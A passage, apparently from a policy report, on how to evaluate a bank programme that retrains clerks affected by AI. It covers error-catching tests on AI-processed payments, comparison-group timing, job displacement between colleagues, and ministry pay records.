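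A short practical test would help explain the results. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) describes an experiment that assesses people before and after a few days of self-study. The Co-Lab could give clerks 50 AI-processed payments containing five hidden errors and count how many they catch. If trained staff find more errors but get no better jobs, the bank would know that the course works and that the problem is a lack of suitable vacancies.

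One year may be too short to see the full effect. In the career conversion study, the pay gain more than doubled after the first year. But the second group becomes less useful as a comparison once it starts training. The firms set no deadline for role-specific training, so a bank with limited places could train the second group 18 months or two years after the first.

A harder problem is that retrained staff may take jobs from their colleagues. If a bank fills ten compliance vacancies with clerks from the trained teams, the trial will show ten successful moves, even though clerks from other teams might have filled the same posts if nobody had been trained. The Co-Lab could check for this by retraining most teams in some departments and only a few in others. If departments with more training don't place more people overall, the training has mainly changed which staff get the jobs.

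The manpower ministry could help by tracking staff after they leave a bank. Its economists have already used pay records covering all resident employees to evaluate career conversion. With the same data, the Co-Lab could find out whether retrained clerks who lose their jobs at one bank find new ones faster or on better pay, which a bank's own records would not show. The ministry's records would not cover foreign staff.
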